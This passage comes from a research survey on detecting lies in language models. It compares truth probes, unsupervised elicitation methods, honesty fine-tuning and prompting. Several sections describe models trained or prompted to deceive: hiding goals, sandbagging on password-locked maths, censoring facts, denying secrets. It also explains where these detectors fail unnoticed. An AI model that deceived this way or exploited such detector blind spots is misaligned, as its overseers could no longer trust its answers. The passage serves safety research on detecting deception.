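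Although this similarity is a good predictor, researchers can't use it to find out where a probe will fail before they have labels for the new setting. Computing the similarity requires a probe for each setting, and training the new probe requires those labels, so the similarity only explains failures that researchers can already measure.

Some of the separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before that training and 0.62 after it. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore work less well on the next, even if the probe and its labels stay the same.

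von Klinski and colleagues tested a wider range of published probes on role-play, using their dataset of characters who reject established facts. In one version of the test, they left each answer under the instructions that had produced it, so the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the other, they placed both answers under the character's instructions. They compared eight published probes, plus a version of one that they had adapted to the format of a chat, with a new probe of their own. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3.

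| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Simple statements as a chatbot's replies (adapted) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
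| Role-played scenes with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the older probes look useful when the true and false answers appear under different instructions, but several score much lower when both appear under the same instructions. The probe based on "Did you lie?" falls from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranks the false answer as more honest than the true one.

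The last column, the obedience test, suggests why. A prompt in this test might ask for 7 + 6 and require the answer in square brackets. The model's reply is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all the older probes scored the wrong answer that followed the rule higher. The one exception scored 0.956, but it tended to rank answers backwards in other tests, so this score is weak evidence that it detects honesty. In ordinary training data, an honest reply is usually also the reply that follows instructions, and the probes had learned at least partly to detect obedience. A model told to play a flat-earther is following instructions when it says the Earth is flat, so these probes may score that statement as honest.

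The new probe is a simple logistic regression trained on facts about city locations, Spanish translations and the symbols of chemical elements. Some of these facts appear in a chat as plain or negated statements. For the others, the prompt tells the model to answer a yes/no question incorrectly, and the training set includes both the false answer that follows this instruction and the true answer that disobeys it, each labelled true or false. Because the obedient answers in this part of the data are false, obedience no longer works as a substitute for truth. The probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models in both versions of the role-play test.

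These results are strong evidence that the label source did not cause the role-play failures. The new probe's labels come from the same sort of fact tables as the early probes' labels, and its facts are no harder to check. The improvement came from changing the training situations. Putting the simple statements into a chat had already raised the score from 0.607 to 0.885 without harder labels. The same reasoning applies to the failures that Ying and colleagues fixed by training on all their sets together.

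The repair is still hard to complete. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the obedience test and the new training data to address the same weakness, so a perfect score on that test is unsurprising. They expect that other misleading patterns remain. On Gemma 4, a Google model, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and on two others, which checked whether it was tracking how likely an answer was or what a character privately believed. But it scored only 0.171 on role-play with shared instructions, where something else misled it that the researchers haven't identified.

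The researchers could detect this failure because they knew what the model believed. They had dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so the truth labels also served as belief labels. When a model lies for reasons of its own, researchers haven't established in advance what it believes. Smith and colleagues describe this lack of belief labels, and a larger collection of known facts would not fix it.

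The role-play results also bear on whether probes track human opinion. Some of the characters hold views that educated people once shared, such as the Ptolemaic astronomer's view that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. The new probe rejected most of their claims, so it does not just track what the current speaker would believe. But the assistant agreed with present-day knowledge in every question that von Klinski and colleagues kept, so a probe that tracked informed opinion in the 2020s would have scored just as well as one that tracked truth.

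## Do methods that train without truth labels avoid the problem?

Unsupervised elicitation might separate truth from informed opinion where training on labelled facts can't, because it relies on general properties of truth. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true. These properties also hold for claims nobody can check, so researchers could in principle train directly on those claims.

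### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the best-known of these methods. The method takes yes/no questions without answers and turns each into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both and record its activations at the last word.

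The activations within a pair differ because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from the activation of each "Yes" statement. They do the same for the "No" statements.

A linear probe then gives the "Yes" statement a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" statement a probability p⁻. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all questions, of

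L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises it unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Here is the loss for the question about cats with some invented scores:

| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
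|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the top row this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This worked on only one model, UnifiedQA. Its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that UnifiedQA still encoded the right answers when it gave wrong ones. But the unusual prompt may have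 confused UnifiedQA without misleading it, because correctly answered questions in the same position affected the models in much the same way.

### Where the labels come back

The "Yes" and "No" verdicts in the table have the same loss, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. Training therefore doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues calculated each probe's accuracy on the test questions under both interpretations and reported the higher one, which requires the answers. They suggest that conjunctions could settle the matter without labels. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" produces a false statement, so a probe that gives such combinations high scores must be using high scores to mean "false".

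A sign is one bit of information, so a few easy labelled questions would normally be enough to set it. This assumes that the sign stays the same on the hard questions. Poulis and colleagues found reversed probes on negated sentences, so that is not guaranteed.

Choosing the better sign also makes weak probes look good. A probe that gets 30% of the questions right goes into the results as 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured how much this matters by scoring probes with random weights. On some easy sets of questions, they averaged 75%. Contrast-consistent search did better, and Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. So training helps, but comparing the results with 50% exaggerates how much.

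Roger then looked for other probes that would do as well. He trained one, trained a second at right angles to it, and continued until he had 20. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Burns answered that if all these probes sort statements into the same two groups, they are equivalent for his purposes. They may well do so on easy questions, but if they disagreed on hard ones, someone would need labels or some other evidence to choose between them.

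A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer for simplicity. For models made of two parts, they chose the part where the probe generally had the lower loss, and this choice requires no labels. But when Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, probes on the last layer of one model, GPT-J, became much less accurate, and probes eight layers earlier did better. He needed the correct answers to see this. Burns and colleagues had also used the correct answers to balance their datasets so that each of the two labels was correct equally often.

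### Many features are consistent

Google DeepMind researchers raised a deeper objection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not the only thing that minimises the loss. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

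[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0 + 0 = 0.

This probe answers "Yes" to every question about animals and "No" to every other question, and no probe can have a lower loss.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, and a linear probe may be unable to compute h from the activations. But it does mean the loss can't explain why the method often works. Farquhar and colleagues propose that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which in ordinary test questions happens to be the right answer.

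They tested this on film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. To each review they added the opinion of an invented expert, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". They chose the opinion at random. On Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not whether the review was positive. Probes trained with labels still worked, so the activations contained the right answer. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

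The probes had found something other than the sentiment of the review. It may have been a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it may have been something simpler, namely whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt.

The consistency requirement may contribute very little. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the differences within pairs, which ignores consistency. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

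A better method could add more rules of logic. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to exclude the silliest features, but they doubt it would exclude other people's beliefs. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people think helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own. A human simulator could also pass every such test, as long as the people it simulates are consistent.

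### Training on the hard questions made things worse

Unsupervised probes are attractive mainly because researchers can fit them to questions that nobody can label. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested this on models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. Contrast-consistent search recovered 0.54 of the gap on Bob's hard questions when researchers fitted it only to Alice's easy ones, but 0.15 when they fitted it to all the examples. Its AUROC fell from about 0.71 to 0.58. The method based on principal component analysis fell from 0.54 of the gap to 0.36.

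The probes fitted to all the examples have an advantage in these figures, because *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used the correct answers to set their sign. One possible reason for the drop is that the truth and the model's answer nearly always match on Alice's easy questions, so a probe that finds either one will give nearly the same results. Bob's questions separate the two, which gives the method a second consistent feature to find.

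The probes were also sensitive to wording. In one model, Mistral 7B, the share recovered by contrast-consistent search fitted to the easy questions fell from 0.67 to about zero when the prompts used a mixture of formats. It rose to 0.52 when every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

Encouragingly, unsupervised probes that did well on Alice's easy questions usually also did well on Bob's hard ones, and they seldom switched to following Bob's answers. Supervised probes were more accurate on average, but they generalised less predictably from Alice's questions to Bob's. So the unsupervised loss may be useful for favouring probes that generalise well, even if it can't replace labels.

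### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization, a newer method developed largely at Anthropic, has much better results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. The model labels a set of examples itself, and the researchers then fine-tune it on those labels or put them in its prompt.

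The method scores a set of labels by

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

The sum measures how easily the model can predict the label yᵢ of each example xᵢ after seeing all the other labelled examples. The term I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled "true", and α sets the balance between the two parts.

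Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table adds some invented probabilities, with α set to 1 and each contradiction counted once.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
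|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.2 | 2 | −2.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.8 | 0 | −4.8 |

Labelling everything "true" makes each label very easy to predict, but claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The second row reverses every label in the first and is just as consistent, but it scores lower because the model already has some idea of what "harmless" means. That understanding largely removes the sign ambiguity, since the task's wording now indicates which labels should be "true".

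Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. It resolves any contradictions this creates, which may mean changing earlier labels.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks.

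At the start, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept. By step 2,560, the chance is about 17%. Accepting some bad changes early stops the search from getting stuck with a poor set of labels. When Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

The table shows Llama 3.1 models' accuracy on test questions. For the comparison with contrast-consistent search, Wen and colleagues used the layer and sign that gave that method its highest accuracy.

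| Task | Supplied labels | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question correct? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

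The supplied labels were correct answers, except in the third row, where each label came from a single crowd worker. Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of results so close to what training on real labels gave. They copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings on another model with separate code.

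The blog posts are the most relevant of these tests because people are bad at inferring a blogger's gender from a post. Five annotators got about 60% right, but the researchers had reliable answers from the bloggers' own profiles. A model that had learned to give the annotators' answers could not have reached 80%. This is evidence that unsupervised training can bring out answers that the available judges can't check. The case is unusual, though, because the writers knew the answer even though it was hidden from readers, and the model has presumably read plenty of text by people whose gender it could infer.

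Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from the Claude 4 Sonnet base model, using a reward model trained on the method's labels. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, and a high score from it does not mean that an answer is true.

To find the method's limits, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. Accuracy was no better than guessing. No method without labels could fairly be expected to find this preference, but the result shows that this one can bring out a concept only if the concept is prominent in the model and the task description points to it. They conclude that people would still have to check that the model has interpreted the description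 as intended.

### Three conditions that benchmarks leave out

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Callum Canavan and colleagues, argues that tests like these are too easy. In the usual benchmarks, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model could give. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

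The unsupervised methods included contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and a variant of internal coherence maximization that needs less compute. In this variant, the model labels some examples, then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues also tested an easy-to-hard probe, which they trained on Marks and Tegmark's labelled number comparisons and applied unchanged to everything else.

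#### Prominent features other than truth

For each GSM8K problem, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues then added a sycophancy cue to the prompt, "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the number from one of the two solutions, picked at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation in one of the solutions mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more prominent to the model.

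Similarly, when the prompt asked whether real political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods did well when the prompt asked about the leaning instead. With online comments, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

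*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy for such distractions. The method sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracts a separate average within each, so that a feature shared by a whole cluster cancels out. Canavan and colleagues later tried it on the problems with the professor, and it made no noticeable difference.

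#### Unbalanced training sets

Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless code to train on, which could be a serious problem for contrast-consistent search. If every claim in the training set is correct, every statement ending in "Yes" is true and every statement ending in "No" is false. The method subtracts a separate average from each group, so it removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

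This is roughly what happened on GSM8K, where unsupervised probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than those trained on balanced sets. But probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as those trained on balanced sets or better, although by the same reasoning they should have done just as badly. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

They then tested a more realistic case, using sequences of ten computer commands in which an AI agent either does only its assigned task or also downloads and runs dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them, reached 0.87 on the larger model.

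Remarkably, a probe trained to compare numbers can detect malware. This is one of the better results for easy labels, but the same method reached only 0.67 on the smaller model. Contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 on that model with a balanced training set, so the model represented more than the easy-to-hard probe found. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so some of the 0.87 could reflect a difference in style.

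In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their own summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that the unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set of commands, partly because of prominent features such as length.

#### Questions without an answer

Some of the questions that people can't settle may be ones the model can't settle either, or may have no correct answer. A good method would give these a score near the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and measured

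relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

where "all scores" gives the two kinds of question equal weight. Suppose the maths scores have a variance of 9 and the political scores a variance of 1 around the same average. The variance of all scores is then 5, and the relative confidence is 4.5 / 5 = 90%. If the method spreads its scores equally widely on both, the result is 50%.

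Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for the value judgments, did much better, so the model can distinguish the two kinds of question. Contrast-consistent search learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of correct answers from incorrect ones. The method in which the model reads its own labels marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues describe this as treating value judgments like ordinary factual questions.

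### Combining easy labels with unsupervised training

Unsupervised methods and labels on easy questions have different weaknesses, so using both might help. An unsupervised method can find the features that are prominent in the hard questions, and a few easy labels might then exclude those unrelated to truth.

Canavan and colleagues tried this in two ways. They trained a single probe to minimise the contrast-consistent loss on the hard questions and the ordinary labelled loss on the easy ones at the same time. They also took the weighted sum of the scores from 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or ones from principal component analysis. In one version, the weight of each probe is proportional to

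e^((AUROC on the easy questions − 0.5) / 0.1).

A probe that scores 0.9 on the easy questions therefore counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6. Another version uses no labels and reverses any probe that disagrees with the running majority.

On the political statements, only combinations of probes from principal component analysis followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. They didn't do so on the online comments, and none of the combinations did well on all three challenges. The study didn't cover fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and it replaced internal coherence maximization with a substitute that takes less compute, so methods it didn't test may do better. Canavan and colleagues also concede that some of their data are artificial, especially the mixture of school mathematics and politics.

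### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods can fail silently, which matters most where people most need these methods. They give the example of a developer who uses one to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the method has found the wrong feature, it still scores every action, and the scores look like those of a working method. The developer might learn of the mistake only after a catastrophe.

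A low training loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth, because Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for an irrelevant property can have a loss of zero. Two unsupervised methods that agree may both have found some other prominent feature.

A method with a good benchmark score can also fail unnoticed, since most of the methods lost more than 10 points on familiar problems after a single sentence was added. Similarly, the easy-to-hard probe's training labels were correct on both Llama models, but someone without labelled malware would have had no obvious way to tell that one version scored 0.87 and the other 0.67.

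Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data that have the same difficulties as the intended use, and offer their own datasets as a start. A method that fails these tests is probably not ready for use, but one that passes could still fail on a real task, because the task may have a difficulty that nobody thought to include.

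## Do probes, honesty training and prompting fail on the same cases?

Any one method can fail unnoticed, so it is sensible to use several. A developer could run a truth probe on a model's replies, ask the model whether each reply was false, and put the same questions to a copy fine-tuned for honesty. Combining methods gives less protection if they miss the same falsehoods.

### What a second and third detector add

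Suppose each of three detectors misses 20% of falsehoods. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of falsehoods (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three.

Now suppose that 10% of falsehoods lie in a common blind spot, where every detector fails. Each detector can still have an overall miss rate of 20% if it misses 11.1% of the remaining falsehoods, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. All three then miss

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101,

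which is 10.1%, or about 1,012 in 10,000. A fourth detector with the same blind spot would reduce this only to 1,001, whereas a fourth independent detector would reduce the 80 to 16.

| Situation | Each detector misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 20% | 0.8% |
| Common blind spot | 20% | 10.1% |
| Common blind spot, but none of its cases in the test set | 11.1% | 0.14% |

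In the last row, developers would measure a joint miss rate of 0.14%. The real rate would be more than 70 times as high, and they could not detect the error from their results.

Detectors can also share partial weak spots. If each of three detectors misses 35% of the harder half of falsehoods and 5% of the easier half, each still misses 20% overall, but all three miss the same 2.15% of falsehoods. That is well above 0.8%, though far below 10.1%.

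The detectors' average scores can't distinguish these situations. If three detectors each miss 20% of the falsehoods, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Measuring it requires running all three on the same replies and counting the falsehoods they all miss. No published study appears to have done this for probes, honesty fine-tuning and prompting, although an appendix could contain such a count. Several studies have run methods from two or three of these families on the same models, so their averages give indirect evidence.

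### Anthropic's five settings

Wang and colleagues tried the widest range of methods. Their average honesty rate was 27% before any intervention, 52% after fine-tuning, and 65% with both fine-tuning and a prompt, but the rates varied widely between the five settings. The table gives the results for the best combination of methods, except in the last row, which compares two methods.

| Setting | What the model misstates or conceals | Honesty |
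|---|---|---|
| Role-played lies | A fact that its role gives it a reason to deny | Near or above 80% |
| Questions that imply harm | The correct multiple-choice answer | Near or above 80% (0% before) |
| Secret instruction | An instruction written in cipher | Near or above 80% |
| Password-locked mathematics | How well it can solve the problem | 58% of the unlocked model's performance |
| Hidden goal | Its drive to exploit biases in reward models | 36% with fine-tuning, 10% with prompting |

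In this study, the hidden-goal model comes closest to being a weak spot for all three methods. Prompting did badly on it, fine-tuning did better but still failed most of the time, and a probe trained on other lies transferred poorly. Prompting uses no truth labels for training, so a shortage of labels can't explain why it did worst. The model may contain little information about its own goal, so Wang and colleagues are unsure how high any method could score on it.

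They also found that an honesty prompt on this model did about as well as their best method when they drew four replies to each question and counted a success if at least one was honest. If prompting always worked on 10% of the questions and never on the rest, four attempts would still succeed only 10% of the time. If each attempt instead had an independent 10% chance, four attempts would succeed 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, close to the 36% from fine-tuning. So at least some of the prompting failures happened by chance, on questions where another attempt could succeed.

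Lie detection improved less. Asking each model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and using a model fine-tuned for honesty with an honesty prompt raised this to 0.88. Wang and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations to push it towards honesty. A steered model used as a classifier averaged only 0.54.

Some settings were much harder than others. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged replies from itself and two fine-tuned versions of itself, its AUROC was 0.95 on the role-played lies, 0.80 on the secret instruction and 0.64 on the password-locked mathematics. Also showing it the model's reasoning raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.04. The mathematics score may be low partly because it is unclear whether wrong answers in that setting are lies.

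Wang and colleagues found that probes did worse than simple prompting, but the evidence is limited. They tried probes on only two of their five settings, the role-played lies and the hidden goal, and then dropped them. On the role-played lies, their best probe for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored well below the 0.964 that earlier researchers had reported with Llama 3.3. Without probe results for the other three settings, nobody can calculate how often probes, honesty training and prompting all missed the same lies.

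Some methods worked very well in only one setting. Adding random noise to the activations did little for honesty in general but worked extremely well on the password-locked model. On the multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues found a single internal feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 for "correct multiple-choice answer", and a detector based on it made no mistakes. These results are good evidence that when a general method fails on some lies, another method may still work. But a developer would have to know which specialised method to use, and Wang and colleagues could identify these successes only because they had the right answers.

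Running several detectors also gives developers more flagged replies to investigate. Most of the detectors in this study each flagged about 5% of replies to ordinary requests, and some of those flags were correct. If three such detectors flagged replies independently, a developer who investigated every flag would check about 14% of ordinary replies. Detectors that share fewer misses may also share fewer false alarms, so a combination that catches more lies could also flag more honest replies.

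### Censored models

Lies that researchers train into a model may be easier or harder to detect than lies that arise in ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore tested open models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and suppress it.

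The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 topics and kept those on which one of the models was least accurate. They used 10 of these questions to tune their methods and 90 to test them. GPT-4.1 mini, which does not share the censorship, supplied more than 1,500 facts for comparison, and one of Google's Gemini models checked the facts and graded the replies. The main tests used two models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

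Fine-tuning the smaller model for honesty on unrelated topics raised the share of facts revealed in ten replies per question from 26% to 73%. Putting 16 correctly answered questions in the prompt also worked well. So did a prompt that dropped the usual chat format and presented the text as a comparison between a "Chinese AI" and an "Unbiased AI", with the model writing the "Unbiased AI" answer. None of the methods eliminated false replies.

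Much of this improvement seems to have little to do with teaching honesty. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat also made the models more truthful, and so did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. If so, prompting and fine-tuning may work here for the same reason, and both might fail on a model that is better at hiding information.

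Results for detecting the false replies were more mixed. Casademunt and colleagues asked the models to classify their own replies in two ways. In "classification", they presented the reply as another model's. In "confession", they asked the model in a follow-up question whether it had just said anything inaccurate. They also trained linear probes on pairs of examples in which the model gives the same factual statement, once after a request for accurate information and once after a request for false information.

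| Detector | Larger model (32 billion) | Smaller model (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Close to GPT-4.1 mini | Close to GPT-4.1 mini |
| Confession | Effective, but more false alarms | Confessed more often after truthful replies than untruthful ones |
| Linear probe | Worse than classification | Nearly as good as classification |
| Classification after honesty fine-tuning | No improvement | Some improvement |

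The detectors were tested on the same replies, and the results for the smaller model show that they did not all fail on the same cases. The probe worked well and the confession prompt was worse than useless, so the probe must have caught some falsehoods that the prompt missed. Because classification and confession are both forms of prompting, the results also show that two methods from the same family can differ more than two from different families.

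Some replies may also be hard for every method to classify. The censored models classified replies almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did, so removing the censorship would have helped little. Casademunt and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to limited ability or ambiguous replies. An ambiguous reply would be difficult for any detector, whatever its training labels and whichever model it is applied to. But similar average performance does not prove that GPT-4.1 mini and the censored models misclassified the same replies.

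### New types of lies

A lie detector can do very well on the kinds of lie it was trained on and much worse on others. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The lies included false statements of fact, flattery of a mistaken user, denials of an ability the model has, and misleading accounts of how the model reached an answer.

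The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the types of lie, with roughly 5,000 examples of each, and tested on the other half. On types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Neither training for longer nor combining more types of lie in the training data closed the gap.

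Detectors carried over mostly to cases that resembled their training examples on the surface. A detector trained on one form of flattery worked reasonably well on other forms. One trained on denials of an ability involving ASCII text worked well on chess games in which the model deliberately played below its strength. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect deliberate underperformance, and those trained on false statements of fact did not work on role-play.

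These new types correspond to the blind spot in the calculation above. A developer whose test set contained only familiar types of lie would measure 0.95 and have no reason to suspect a problem. But this study can't show whether probes would also have missed the new types, because Hopkins and colleagues didn't test probes.

Prompting alone did much better on a larger model. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the lie and the wording. The failure to generalize was therefore shown only for fine-tuned Gemma models, and may not hold for all methods that ask a model about its lies. Hopkins and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models, but the results were inconclusive because the prompted scores were already so high.

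The first labels for the replies came from comparing a model's answers with and without pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

### Liars' Bench and trained liars

Researchers had already seen similar failures on Liars' Bench, a test set that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025. It contains both prompted lies and lies trained into a model. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), baseline detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another, especially when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

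*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) summarises the Liars' Bench results using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. In many of the settings, an activation probe and a quite different detector, which asks unrelated questions after a suspected lie, both scored close to 0.5.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested such detectors on 13 models they had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female or a habit of inventing academic citations. The models mention the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. The table gives the median balanced accuracy on these models and on ordinary prompted lies. For the last column, they put the instructions for the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of fine-tuning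 the model.

| Detector | Lies elicited by prompts | Lies from training | Gender secret in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | Near 0.5 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | Near 0.5 |
| Probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

All three detectors did much worse on the trained liars, but the last column shows at least two causes. The probe in the top row and the unrelated questions failed on the gender secret even without fine-tuning, so they don't seem to generalize to this style of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe handled the same secret when it was given in a prompt, so fine-tuning probably caused its failure.

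A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. But Cooney and colleagues kept only replies in which the reasoning clearly revealed the secret, which gave this detector an advantage.

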